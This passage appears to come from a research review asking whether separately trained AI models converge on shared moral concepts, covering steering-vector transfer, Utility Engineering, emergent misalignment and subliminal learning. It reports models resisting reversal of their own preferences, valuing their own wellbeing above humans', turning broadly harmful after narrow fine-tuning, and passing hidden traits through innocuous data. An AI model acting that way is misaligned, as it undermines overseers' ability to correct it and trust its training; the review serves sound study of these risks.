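3. They measured how far the vectors of 1,000 other English terms extended along each direction. If *a*_w and *b*_w are the vectors of term *w* in the two models after the rotation, and *u*_A and *u*_B are the directions, the disagreement is the average over all terms of |⟨*a*_w, *u*_A⟩ − ⟨*b*_w, *u*_B⟩|.
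4. They subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting point.

| What the two models had in common | English documents | Disagreement between two English-only models | Median extra disagreement with a second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 3.20 | 0.53 |
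| Total training | Different | 3.20 | 0.32 |

Learning a second language changes where a model places English concepts. The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on which second language the model learned. But the change was small, adding 7 to 17% to the disagreement that random starting points had already produced.

The 1,000 cultural terms covered food, clothing and festivals as well as values and law. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested 100 common physical words, such as names of body parts. A second language increased disagreement by an average of 0.48 for the physical words and 0.39 for the cultural terms. These results give no sign that value-laden concepts are less stable than concrete ones. The words that shared almost no near neighbours across models included "integrity" and "governance", but also "bamboo" and "espresso".

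These models are a poor guide to large ones. They learned from at most about 100 million tokens, and even two English-only models differed on about 77% of a term's 25 nearest neighbours. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only one size of model, so their results cannot show whether agreement grows with size.

### Moral concepts inside larger models

Other researchers have looked for moral concepts in larger models, mostly one model at a time. Two of these studies use moral foundations theory, a psychological theory in which moral judgement draws on several distinct concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Some versions add liberty.

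Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which have learned only to predict text, and the other seven were the same models after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For each moral foundation, they subtracted a model's average vector for contrasting scenarios from its average vector for short scenarios about the foundation. They then checked whether the vectors for Reddit posts that people had labelled with the foundation extended further in the resulting direction than the vectors for comparison posts.

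They found some separation for all five foundations in all seven base models, but the weakest cases were close to chance. On one measure, the probability that a labelled post scores higher than a comparison post, the lowest values were just above 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. They also reported results from the layer with the greatest separation, which favours high scores, as does picking the best layer pair when comparing two networks. The result supports the view that base models can tell moral concerns apart, but it doesn't show that different models do so in the same way.

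Post-training changed the model families in different ways. The separation for care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, while in Qwen2.5-7B the separation fell for all five foundations, by between 0.09 and 0.34. The base models had scored between 0.16 and 0.71 on this scale. Yu and colleagues also used the directions as steering vectors and measured how much the models' answers to a moral questionnaire changed. After post-training, the effect was about three and a half times as strong in Llama-3.1-8B, but two to four times weaker in the Qwen models. The AI in the hospital example would be a post-trained assistant, so similarity among base models would not be enough to support the anchoring claim.

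#### How are moral concepts arranged?

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured the angles between moral concepts in three models from one laboratory: OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, OLMo-2 with 7 billion, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its network for each token. For each of six moral foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear classifier on 32 pairs of sentences, each made up of a moral sentence and a neutral one with similar length, structure and topic. The classifier's weights give a direction for the foundation, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they align.

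In a middle layer of the smallest model, the directions for different moral foundations had an average cosine of 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson built directions for six non-moral concepts in the same way, including tense, sentiment and grammaticality, and their average cosine was only 0.013. The moral concepts therefore had something in common. It may be emotional charge, because moral sentences tend to be emotional. The study did not include emotional but non-moral concepts, so it could not rule this out.

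The average overlap was similar in all three models.

| Model | Average cosine between moral foundations, lowest to highest layer |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 0.22 to 0.27 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| OLMoE | 0.22 to 0.29 |

However, two models can have the same average cosine and still arrange the concepts differently. For example, care could have a cosine of 0.4 with sanctity and 0.1 with loyalty in one model, and the reverse in the other. Care and sanctity were the pair that most consistently grouped together in both OLMoE and the smallest model, which is some evidence of a common arrangement. Neither model showed the division that the theory predicts between concerns that protect individuals and concerns that bind groups, but the test was too weak to rule it out because there are only ten ways to split six concepts into two groups of three.

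The directions also depended heavily on the example sentences. Reblitz-Richardson derived a second set of directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from published moral scenarios. The two directions for liberty were 78 degrees apart (cosine 0.21), and the two for authority were 86 degrees apart (cosine 0.07). Some of this difference is noise, because the second set used only five scenarios per foundation. But if changing the examples moves the authority direction this much within one network, comparisons between networks will also depend on which examples researchers choose.

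Many moral decisions involve a conflict between two concerns, such as care and authority when a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Reblitz-Richardson trained classifiers for 15 kinds of dilemma and measured how much of each classifier's direction lay in the plane spanned by the directions for the two concerns involved. The share was about 12%, compared with 4% for the planes of unrelated concerns. Much of the rest may reflect the storytelling style of the dilemmas. Still, two networks could share directions for care and authority but represent a conflict between them differently.

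### Carrying a value concept into another model

Steering vectors allow a more direct comparison between models. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors for eleven concepts between the chat models Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They ran the same texts through two models and used least squares to fit a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's. Then they applied the map to a steering vector from the first model and added the result to the second.

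The table shows some of the results for vectors sent from Qwen2 to Llama3.1. The first four rows give the average probability of the answer that expresses the concept. Corrigibility here means accepting correction or changes to one's goals, and sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. The fairness row gives the frequency of gendered words such as "women" and "female", so a lower number counts as fairer.

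| Concept | No steering | Llama3.1's own vector | Qwen2's vector, map fitted on the same concept | Qwen2's vector, map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 82% | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Survival instinct | 43% | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 63% | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| Refusal | 77% | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Fairness | 92% | 36% | 54% | 44% |

The direction for harmfulness also carried over between models.

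The close match between the second and third columns may say little about shared concepts. For the concepts in the first four rows, a steering vector is the average difference between paired examples:

*v* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ⁺ − *s*ᵢ⁻)

Here *s*ᵢ⁺ and *s*ᵢ⁻ are the source model's vectors for the positive and negative example in pair *i*. Suppose the map *M* sends each of these vectors exactly to the receiving model's vector for the same text, *r*ᵢ⁺ or *r*ᵢ⁻. A linear map preserves sums and differences, so

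*M*(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ⁺ − *r*ᵢ⁻)

which is the receiving model's own steering vector. When there are fewer example texts than dimensions, such an exact fit is possible for almost any two models, even if they have no concepts in common. These models' vectors have several thousand dimensions.

The last column avoids this problem because the map is fitted on examples of a different concept. Huang and colleagues reported such results for seven concepts and six pairings of source and receiver. When the models chose between two given answers, 38 of the 42 transfers moved the probability in the intended direction. Only 26 worked when the models wrote free answers and another model scored them. The models' own vectors also did worse on free answers, with 16 of 21 working. The question format may explain the gap. All seven concepts used two-choice questions, so a map fitted on one concept could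 also transfer whatever helps a model choose between two answers.

Murphy and Brostow fitted their rotation on unrelated words, so their transfers of character traits are better evidence. Both studies suggest that a common arrangement of vectors extends to concepts close to values. Neither shows that two models would apply a concept to the same cases. For example, a vector that makes a model write "women" less often might not change what it writes about an unequal inheritance.

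### One value in many languages

A model trained on several languages might represent fairness differently in each if different cultures mean different things by "fair". Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, tested seven value concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, in 16 languages. They machine-translated English examples of each concept into the other 15 languages. For each language, they computed a direction in the model's representations from pairs of positive and negative examples, then checked whether it ranked new pairs correctly.

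The largest BLOOMZ model, which was trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages, ranked more than 81% of pairs correctly in 10 of the 12 tested languages that were in its training data. Guessing would give 50%.

The directions for different languages were often less alike. In BLOOMZ, the directions for the four languages with the least training text (each 0.5% of the total or less) were the least similar to the others. In Llama2, which was trained mostly on English, the English directions differed from those for the other languages, which resembled one another. When Xu and colleagues compared only languages with similar amounts of training text, related languages had more similar directions (with a correlation of 0.77 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama2 model), as did languages with similar grammar.

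The similarity between directions depended on the amount of text and how the languages were related. This is only weak evidence about culture, because the examples in every language were translated from the same English ones. The researchers acknowledge that this overlooks cultural differences.

In a newer paper, *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from Chinese instead. They used 12 values from a Chinese framework, including harmony, patriotism, equality and the rule of law. They generated dilemmas in Chinese on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*, then translated them into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. In each dilemma, one option upheld the value and the other put short-term or personal gain first. Value vectors derived from the Chinese examples also steered models in the other five languages.

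The same dilemma could still get a different answer in another language. Mistral-7B's agreement with the option that upheld the value averaged 63.6 in Chinese and 88.1 in English, although its weaker Chinese may explain the gap. The transfer between languages may also not be specific to each value. The rejected option always favoured personal or short-term gain, so a general direction for selflessness could have steered the model towards many of the 12 values at once.

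*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) likewise found that value vectors worked in every language it tested, including in four additional models from the Qwen and Gemma families. But all these comparisons are within single models, so they aren't evidence that separately trained networks converge. A network that represents fairness in six languages uses the same weights for all of them, and translated texts in its training data can teach it which words correspond.

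### Do models agree because they read the same text?

Overlapping training text could by itself explain any agreement between language models about values. Models may represent "fair" similarly because they have seen people use the word similarly, even if it refers to nothing in the world beyond those people's habits and opinions.

One version of this explanation is that models agree because they have read the same documents. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it by giving some pairs of models different English documents. If shared documents produced the agreement, these pairs should have disagreed more. The median extra disagreement rose slightly in one comparison and fell in the other, with no consistent change across the eight languages.

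However, two models can read different documents and still learn the same usage. All the English documents in this experiment came from one collection of conversations, children's books, educational material, subtitles and similar sources. A model that reads one half of a set of children's books will learn much the same idea of sharing as a model that reads the other half. The experiment weakens the explanation based on repeated documents, but not the broader explanation that the models learned the same usage.

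The results from larger models don't settle the broader explanation either. Reblitz-Richardson's three models all came from one laboratory and were trained on similar text. Llama and Qwen are a better comparison because their developers are American and Chinese, respectively, but both were trained on English as well as other languages.

Researchers could test the explanations by training one group of models on text from a community that values equal shares and another on text from a community that rewards contribution, with as little contact between the communities as possible. They could then compare how the two groups represent concrete words such as "dog" and value-laden words such as "fair". If only "dog" converged across the groups, shared usage would better explain the agreement seen today. If both words converged, shared text could no longer explain it.

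Even then, the models might not have found a moral fact. Communities may develop similar ideas of fairness because most of them have to divide food, raise children and deal with people who break promises. That would be enough for the first two premises of the anchoring claim. But the shared concept would then depend on human needs, so a system that learned mainly from something other than human life would be less likely to acquire it.

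### What do philosophical accounts predict?

Philosophers have long argued about whether people with different moral views share moral concepts. The accounts below were not about neural networks, so the predictions about networks are extrapolations.

#### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that no argument can settle disputes over some concepts, even though each side has good reasons. His examples included art, democracy and social justice. Such a concept expresses approval of something with several parts, and people can reasonably rank the parts differently. They still share a concept because they all accept the authority of the same past example, and each side claims to continue it best.

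Fairness in dividing an inheritance seems to be a case where people agree on which considerations matter but disagree about how much each one does. One sister may want equal shares, another may want more for the brother who is poor, and a third may want more for the sibling who looked after their parents.

On Gallie's account, models trained on different cultures' texts should agree that fairness is good, and mostly agree on which considerations are relevant to it, but differ in how heavily they weight each one. More text from the same cultures would not remove this difference, as in the earlier example of "fair" and "equal split". A model trained on all the cultures' texts together might balance the considerations in a way that matches nobody's view.

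In the measurements discussed earlier, this could appear as equal shares, need and contribution all being neighbours of "fair" in every model, but at distances that differ between models. Networks already show this pattern for ordinary photographs and captions, so finding it for fairness would not be enough to support Gallie.

#### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed another argument in *New Wave Moral Realism Meets Moral Twin Earth* (1991), against a theory that moral words get their meaning the way "water" does. On this theory, "water" refers to H₂O because H₂O causes people to use the word as they do. If a different liquid filled the lakes on an imaginary planet, people there who said "water" would be talking about that liquid, and would not be disagreeing with us about water.

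Horgan and Timmons imagined a planet, Moral Twin Earth, where different things cause people to use moral words. Suppose that on Earth the consequences of an act ultimately determine whether people call it "wrong", while on Moral Twin Earth it depends on whether the act breaks a duty. People on both planets use the word to condemn acts and decide what to do. If an Earthling says that breaking a particular promise is right and a Twin Earthling says it is wrong, they seem to disagree about the same question. Horgan and Timmons concluded that a moral word cannot get its meaning from whatever causes people to use it.

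Models trained on the two planets' texts should therefore represent the role of "wrong" similarly but differ on which acts are wrong. In both sets of texts, blame, apology and punishment would follow the word. A steering vector for "wrong" taken from one model could make the other condemn things more often, and most transfer tests would count that as a success. A classifier for wrong acts could also transfer but misjudge the promise by the receiving planet's standards. The classifier's error matters more for the anchoring claim, because a system has to recognise which acts are harmful as well as avoid those it classes as harmful.

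Some philosophers reject the argument's central intuition, holding that the two peoples mean different things and only seem to disagree because their plans conflict. If these philosophers are right, the prediction would not change much, because the models would still sort acts differently.

#### Natural candidates for reference

A different reply appeals to an idea from David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). The way people use a word usually fits many possible meanings. Lewis proposed that some properties are better candidates than others because they mark real divisions in the world, as "green" does better than "green until 2030 and blue afterwards". Mark van Roojen applied this idea to Moral Twin Earth in *Knowing Enough to Disagree* (2006), and Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson defended a version of it in *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth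 Problem* (2016). If one property is a much better candidate than its rivals, both planets' words can refer to it even though people use them differently, in which case people on at least one planet are mistaken about which acts are wrong.

This is the most promising account for the anchoring claim because it implies that moral words refer to the same property. But two peoples can refer to the same property and still hold different beliefs about it. A language model learns from what people write, so a model trained on text from the planet where people are mistaken would learn their mistaken beliefs.

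For the models to converge, learning would also have to favour the more natural property. A bias towards simplicity might do this if representing that property were the simplest way to predict the text. But the mistaken planet's text follows its people's beliefs, so the simplest way to predict it may be to represent those beliefs. On this account, models from different cultures could therefore disagree about fairness, and they will agree only if their writers' mistakes leave some trace that a model could use to correct them.

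## Do networks that share a concept also value the same things?

An AI could represent consent perfectly and have no tendency to respect it, just as a con artist has to understand trust, often better than his victims do, to exploit it. The claim that shared concepts anchor an AI's values therefore needs a separate premise about motivation.

### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), is the classic statement of this gap. Its orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it can have. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, even one as odd as counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated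 goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could hold every true belief about harm without being moved to act by any of them. Bostrom does not rely on this view, because even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them.

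A serious reply is that moral facts may motivate anyone who fully understands them. On this view, someone who agrees that cruelty is wrong but sees no reason to avoid it doesn't fully understand what "wrong" means. Networks that fully converged on the concept would then converge on the motive too. Bostrom answers that an agent could excel at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty full understanding requires.

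His answer protects the thesis partly by defining intelligence narrowly. Even if it is correct, it does little to support the anchoring claim. Similarity scores and classifiers measure how a network sorts cases. If understanding "wrong" also requires being motivated to avoid what is wrong, these methods cannot show that a network understands the word.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a critical reading of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, stresses that his defence assumes only that an AI *could* have stable and overwhelming final goals. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* likewise defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Both claims could be true even if ordinary training gives most networks similar values.

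### Do more capable models prefer the same things?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such similarity in 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary language models.

1. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact.
2. They showed a model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked ten times and also swapped the order of the options.
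3. They fitted a utility to each outcome, which is a number for how much the model favours it. Each utility has an average *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the fitted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

   P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

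Utilities fit a model's preferences badly if those preferences form cycles, as when it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. These cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest. Linear read-outs could predict the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

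Mazeika and colleagues treated each model's utilities as a vector and computed the cosine similarity for every pair of models. Across model families, the similarity rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The researchers suggest that this happens because the models are pre-trained on overlapping data, which would make their evaluations converge as their descriptions of the world do.

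The rise in similarity with ability may partly reflect noise. A model that often answers at random gets noisy utilities, which lowers its measured similarity to every other model. The smaller models were less decisive, so measured similarity could have risen with ability even if all the models had the same underlying preferences. Training after pre-training could also have contributed, because the developers of these chat models had trained them to meet broadly similar standards of good behaviour.

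#### Convergence on values that nobody chose

Mazeika and colleagues call some of the shared values undesirable. They compared models' preferences over 150 US policies and found that most models clustered together politically, which they describe as a bias. A more welcome tendency was that more capable models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force.

They also estimated how many lives from one country a model would trade for one life from another. They fitted a curve for each country,

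*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives saved, and compared the numbers that gave equal utility. GPT-4o's choices implied a trade of about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also placed the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These figures come from one model, so they do not show that other models share its exchange rates. But together with the political clustering, they show why agreement between models cannot certify a value as correct.

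#### Would the models keep these values?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to evaluate futures in which their own preferences had reversed. If a model strongly preferred less poverty to a kayak, for example, one option described a future in which it preferred the kayak. Larger models tended to give lower ratings to reversals of stronger preferences.

Bostrom had predicted something similar for advanced agents. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. This could keep its values stable without any convergence, but it would preserve bad values as well as good ones.

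Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the models' answers did not amount to resistance. In a further experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 questions to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its preferences changed easily, though the model was small.

A prompt can greatly change the preferences a model expresses, without any training. When the researchers told a language model to answer as particular politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. Playing a role is different from having a motive, but the same weights produced all these preferences. What a network has learned about a policy therefore does not determine whether its answers will favour it.

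### Do the preferences survive a change of format?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) argue that such preferences depend heavily on how researchers ask about them. They gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion-survey questions. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the answer's text, often changed the responses by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys.

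They then repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o, using 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the neutral answer for every pair.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They noticed that a model sometimes picks "A" whichever outcome comes first, and interpret this as indifference. GPT-4o did this when choosing between a car and $3,000, but it consistently took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 preference, which made the utilities fit better. Their results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were also stable across seven languages and when the questions were reworded, contained typing errors or used different option labels.

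These checks answer the objection about wording, but none of them let the model decline to choose. The neutral answers may be what GPT-4o learned to say about human equality, while the forced choices reveal a weak tendency. Or the forced choices may create a ranking that has no effect elsewhere. For an assistant that is free to treat patients equally, the neutral answer may be the better guide to its behavior. Khan and colleagues retested only one model's exchange rates and calculated them differently, so their result doesn't challenge the similarity between models' utilities, though it does weaken the case for calling those utilities values.

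Newer studies confirm that the choices are orderly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, and correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. But it reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied choices between real-world tasks and again found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. It also cites research in which different models stated almost identical values, agreeing far more than people do, but often behaved in ways that didn't match those values.

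Models are not coherent in every kind of judgement. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a user would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If someone would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another, they should pay $50 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers often broke this rule. These answers were about a user's preferences rather than the model's own, so they do not directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues.

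There is therefore fairly good evidence that models make similar, orderly choices when asked, but much weaker evidence that those choices guide what the models do. The anchoring claim depends on that link between choices and behavior.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning experiments show more directly how a concept relates to a disposition. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a wider set of 48. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broadly harmful behaviour emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented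 the same code as material for a security course.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked whether different harmful training sets change a model in the same way. They derived a direction for misalignment from each fine-tuned model's activations, and the directions from models trained on different data mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Removing a direction found in one model also reduced misaligned behaviour in others. All the models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, so the result concerns related fine-tuned models, not networks trained separately from scratch.

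#### The aligned model already has the representation

Nadaf looked for the source of such directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model process the same response twice, first after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and then after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. He did this in four domains, including code. The resulting four-dimensional subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, while random ones would have about 0.0008.

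He then fine-tuned the model on harmful data. With this subspace intact, 27.7% of its answers were misaligned. When he removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, none were. Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. Adding the first subspace to the model without fine-tuning it produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

The fall to zero is less informative than it looks, because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on. The opposite experiment is stronger evidence. Strengthening a representation of reckless speakers already in an apparently well-behaved model could produce reckless behaviour. Nadaf tested only one model, and his fine-tunes did not reproduce the difference between insecure code and code for a security course.

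Other research suggests that such representations come from writing about immoral characters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of GPT-4o. The feature that steered the model most strongly towards misalignment was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning of four open-weight models strengthened features for deception, manipulation and similar traits. Steering a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and could also bring misaligned models' rate of such answers back to nearly its original level. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about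 villains and domination.

A model needs some representation of villains to predict stories about them, so every capable model could converge on a similar one. A model can use that same representation to warn about a villain or to imitate one.

#### How general is the shared direction?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that misalignment has a single direction. They compared directions from models fine-tuned on different data, including the same content rewritten as computer code. One dataset, "odd tastes," taught a model to express unpopular preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

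| Base model | Fine-tuning data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

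The directions were similar when the training sets shared a conversational format, and much less similar when one set looked like code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice even increased its misalignment. Li and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model behaved worst on prompts whose representations in the original model were close to those of the harmful training data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the harmfulness of the model's response averaged −0.73.

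On this account, the effect of harmful training is strongest near the training examples and weakens with distance, so checking for a single "evil" direction is risky as a general safety test. The account still supports the distinction between concept and disposition, because the original model's representation helped determine where the harmful behaviour spread.

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned small models from four separately trained families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral) on the same insecure code, then counted how many of 115 answers to non-coding questions contained code or references to insecure code. Subtracting each model's own misalignment direction reduced the count by between 21 and 51.

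Syed also used linear maps to carry each direction into the other models. Six of the 12 transfers reduced the count, by 13 to 46, but random or perpendicular directions of the same length worked about as well, so the reductions are not evidence that the models shared a direction. He fitted each map on 115 prompts, which may be too few. Murphy and Brostow, who successfully transferred character traits, used 6,000 words. Syed's measure also counts stray code, which is not necessarily harmful. It is still unknown whether separately trained models become misaligned along corresponding directions.

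### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a preference through data with no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains more than correctly formatted numbers.
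3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B. They called it subliminal learning and found that it largely required the teacher and student to share a base model.

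A simplified calculation shows why a common starting point could matter. Suppose the student's weights are *θ*, and the teacher's are *θ* + Δ, where the small change Δ makes it favour cats. For a given input, let *J* be the table of rates at which the outputs change with the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step of size *η* changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

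⟨Δ, *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ⟩ = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, even if the input is a list of numbers. A student with a different starting point has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation explains the idea but doesn't prove the experimental result, because the teacher in the number experiments gets its preference from a prompt, not from a change in weights.

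#### Does the trait cross between model families?

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer in both directions between OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often each student named the animal before and after training on the other model's numbers.

| Animal | Qwen student, before → after | OLMo student, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% → 1.2% | 1.5% → 1.7% |
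| Dog | 10.1% → 5.2% | 11.9% → 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% → 2.6% | 11.3% → 6.2% |

None of these changes is a clear transfer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used far more data, a million lists written by a Qwen model that favored cats. A Qwen student trained on the lists named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. A Llama student trained on the same lists did so in only a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training, so the trait did transfer between model families, but much more weakly than within one.

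Both students could presumably represent cats before training on the number lists. The lists affected their preferences differently, so part of what carried the preference must have been specific to the Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that teacher and student need the same internal links between a preference and small shifts in the numbers, and that training on similar data may not produce those links. Convergence on the concept "cat" would not create or remove them.

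The evidence suggests that traits transfer much more easily between closely related models, but a common starting point is not strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between base models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures, although it could be stronger in one direction than the other. Studies cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also suggest that ordinary language carries traits between model families more readily than numbers do.

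Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. They found that transfer was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that transfer did not require LoRA in its base models.

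In the experiments by Nief and colleagues, the preference also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, and in 12.9% when tested with no system prompt. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%. A developer who tested that student only without the system prompt could easily have missed the change.

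## Are the shared representations human ones, and would they remain so beyond human ability?

The anchoring claim also requires that the concepts networks share are the ones humans mean. Comparing networks only with one another cannot test this.

Researchers have compared networks with people in two main ways. They record people's brain activity while they look at photographs or listen to stories, then test how well a network's activations predict that activity. They also ask people which of several objects are most alike, and check whether the network's representations imply the same choice. Both methods have mostly been used on visible objects and ordinary language, so they provide little direct evidence about whether networks and people represent concepts such as consent in the same way.

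### Are the shared dimensions the human ones?

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) asked whether the parts of a vision network that other networks share are also the parts that resemble the human brain. They compared networks with different random starting points, architectures or training tasks, and split their activations into more than 200,000 dimensions.

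Each dimension received two scores. Its universality is how well a weighted sum of another network's activations predicts it, using the median across all the other networks in the group. Its brain similarity is how well a weighted sum of activity in a person's visual cortex predicts it, averaged over eight people who had viewed the same 872 photographs in a brain scanner.

Most dimensions scored low on both universality across networks and predictability from brain activity. The few that recurred across networks were also the ones that brain activity predicted best, and the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.61 to 0.68 in the three groups of trained networks. Part of this correlation arises because the dimensions along which activations vary most also tend to be the most universal. After Chen and Bonner controlled for that, the correlation fell to between 0.29 and 0.40. Untrained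 networks also shared dimensions, but these resembled brain activity much less, so training contributes to the match.

When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions, its measured similarity to the brain changed little. In deep layers, the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by meaning, with clusters for animals, food and sports. Fewer than ten dimensions can capture only broad distinctions, and the agreement between vision models and language models is similarly coarse.

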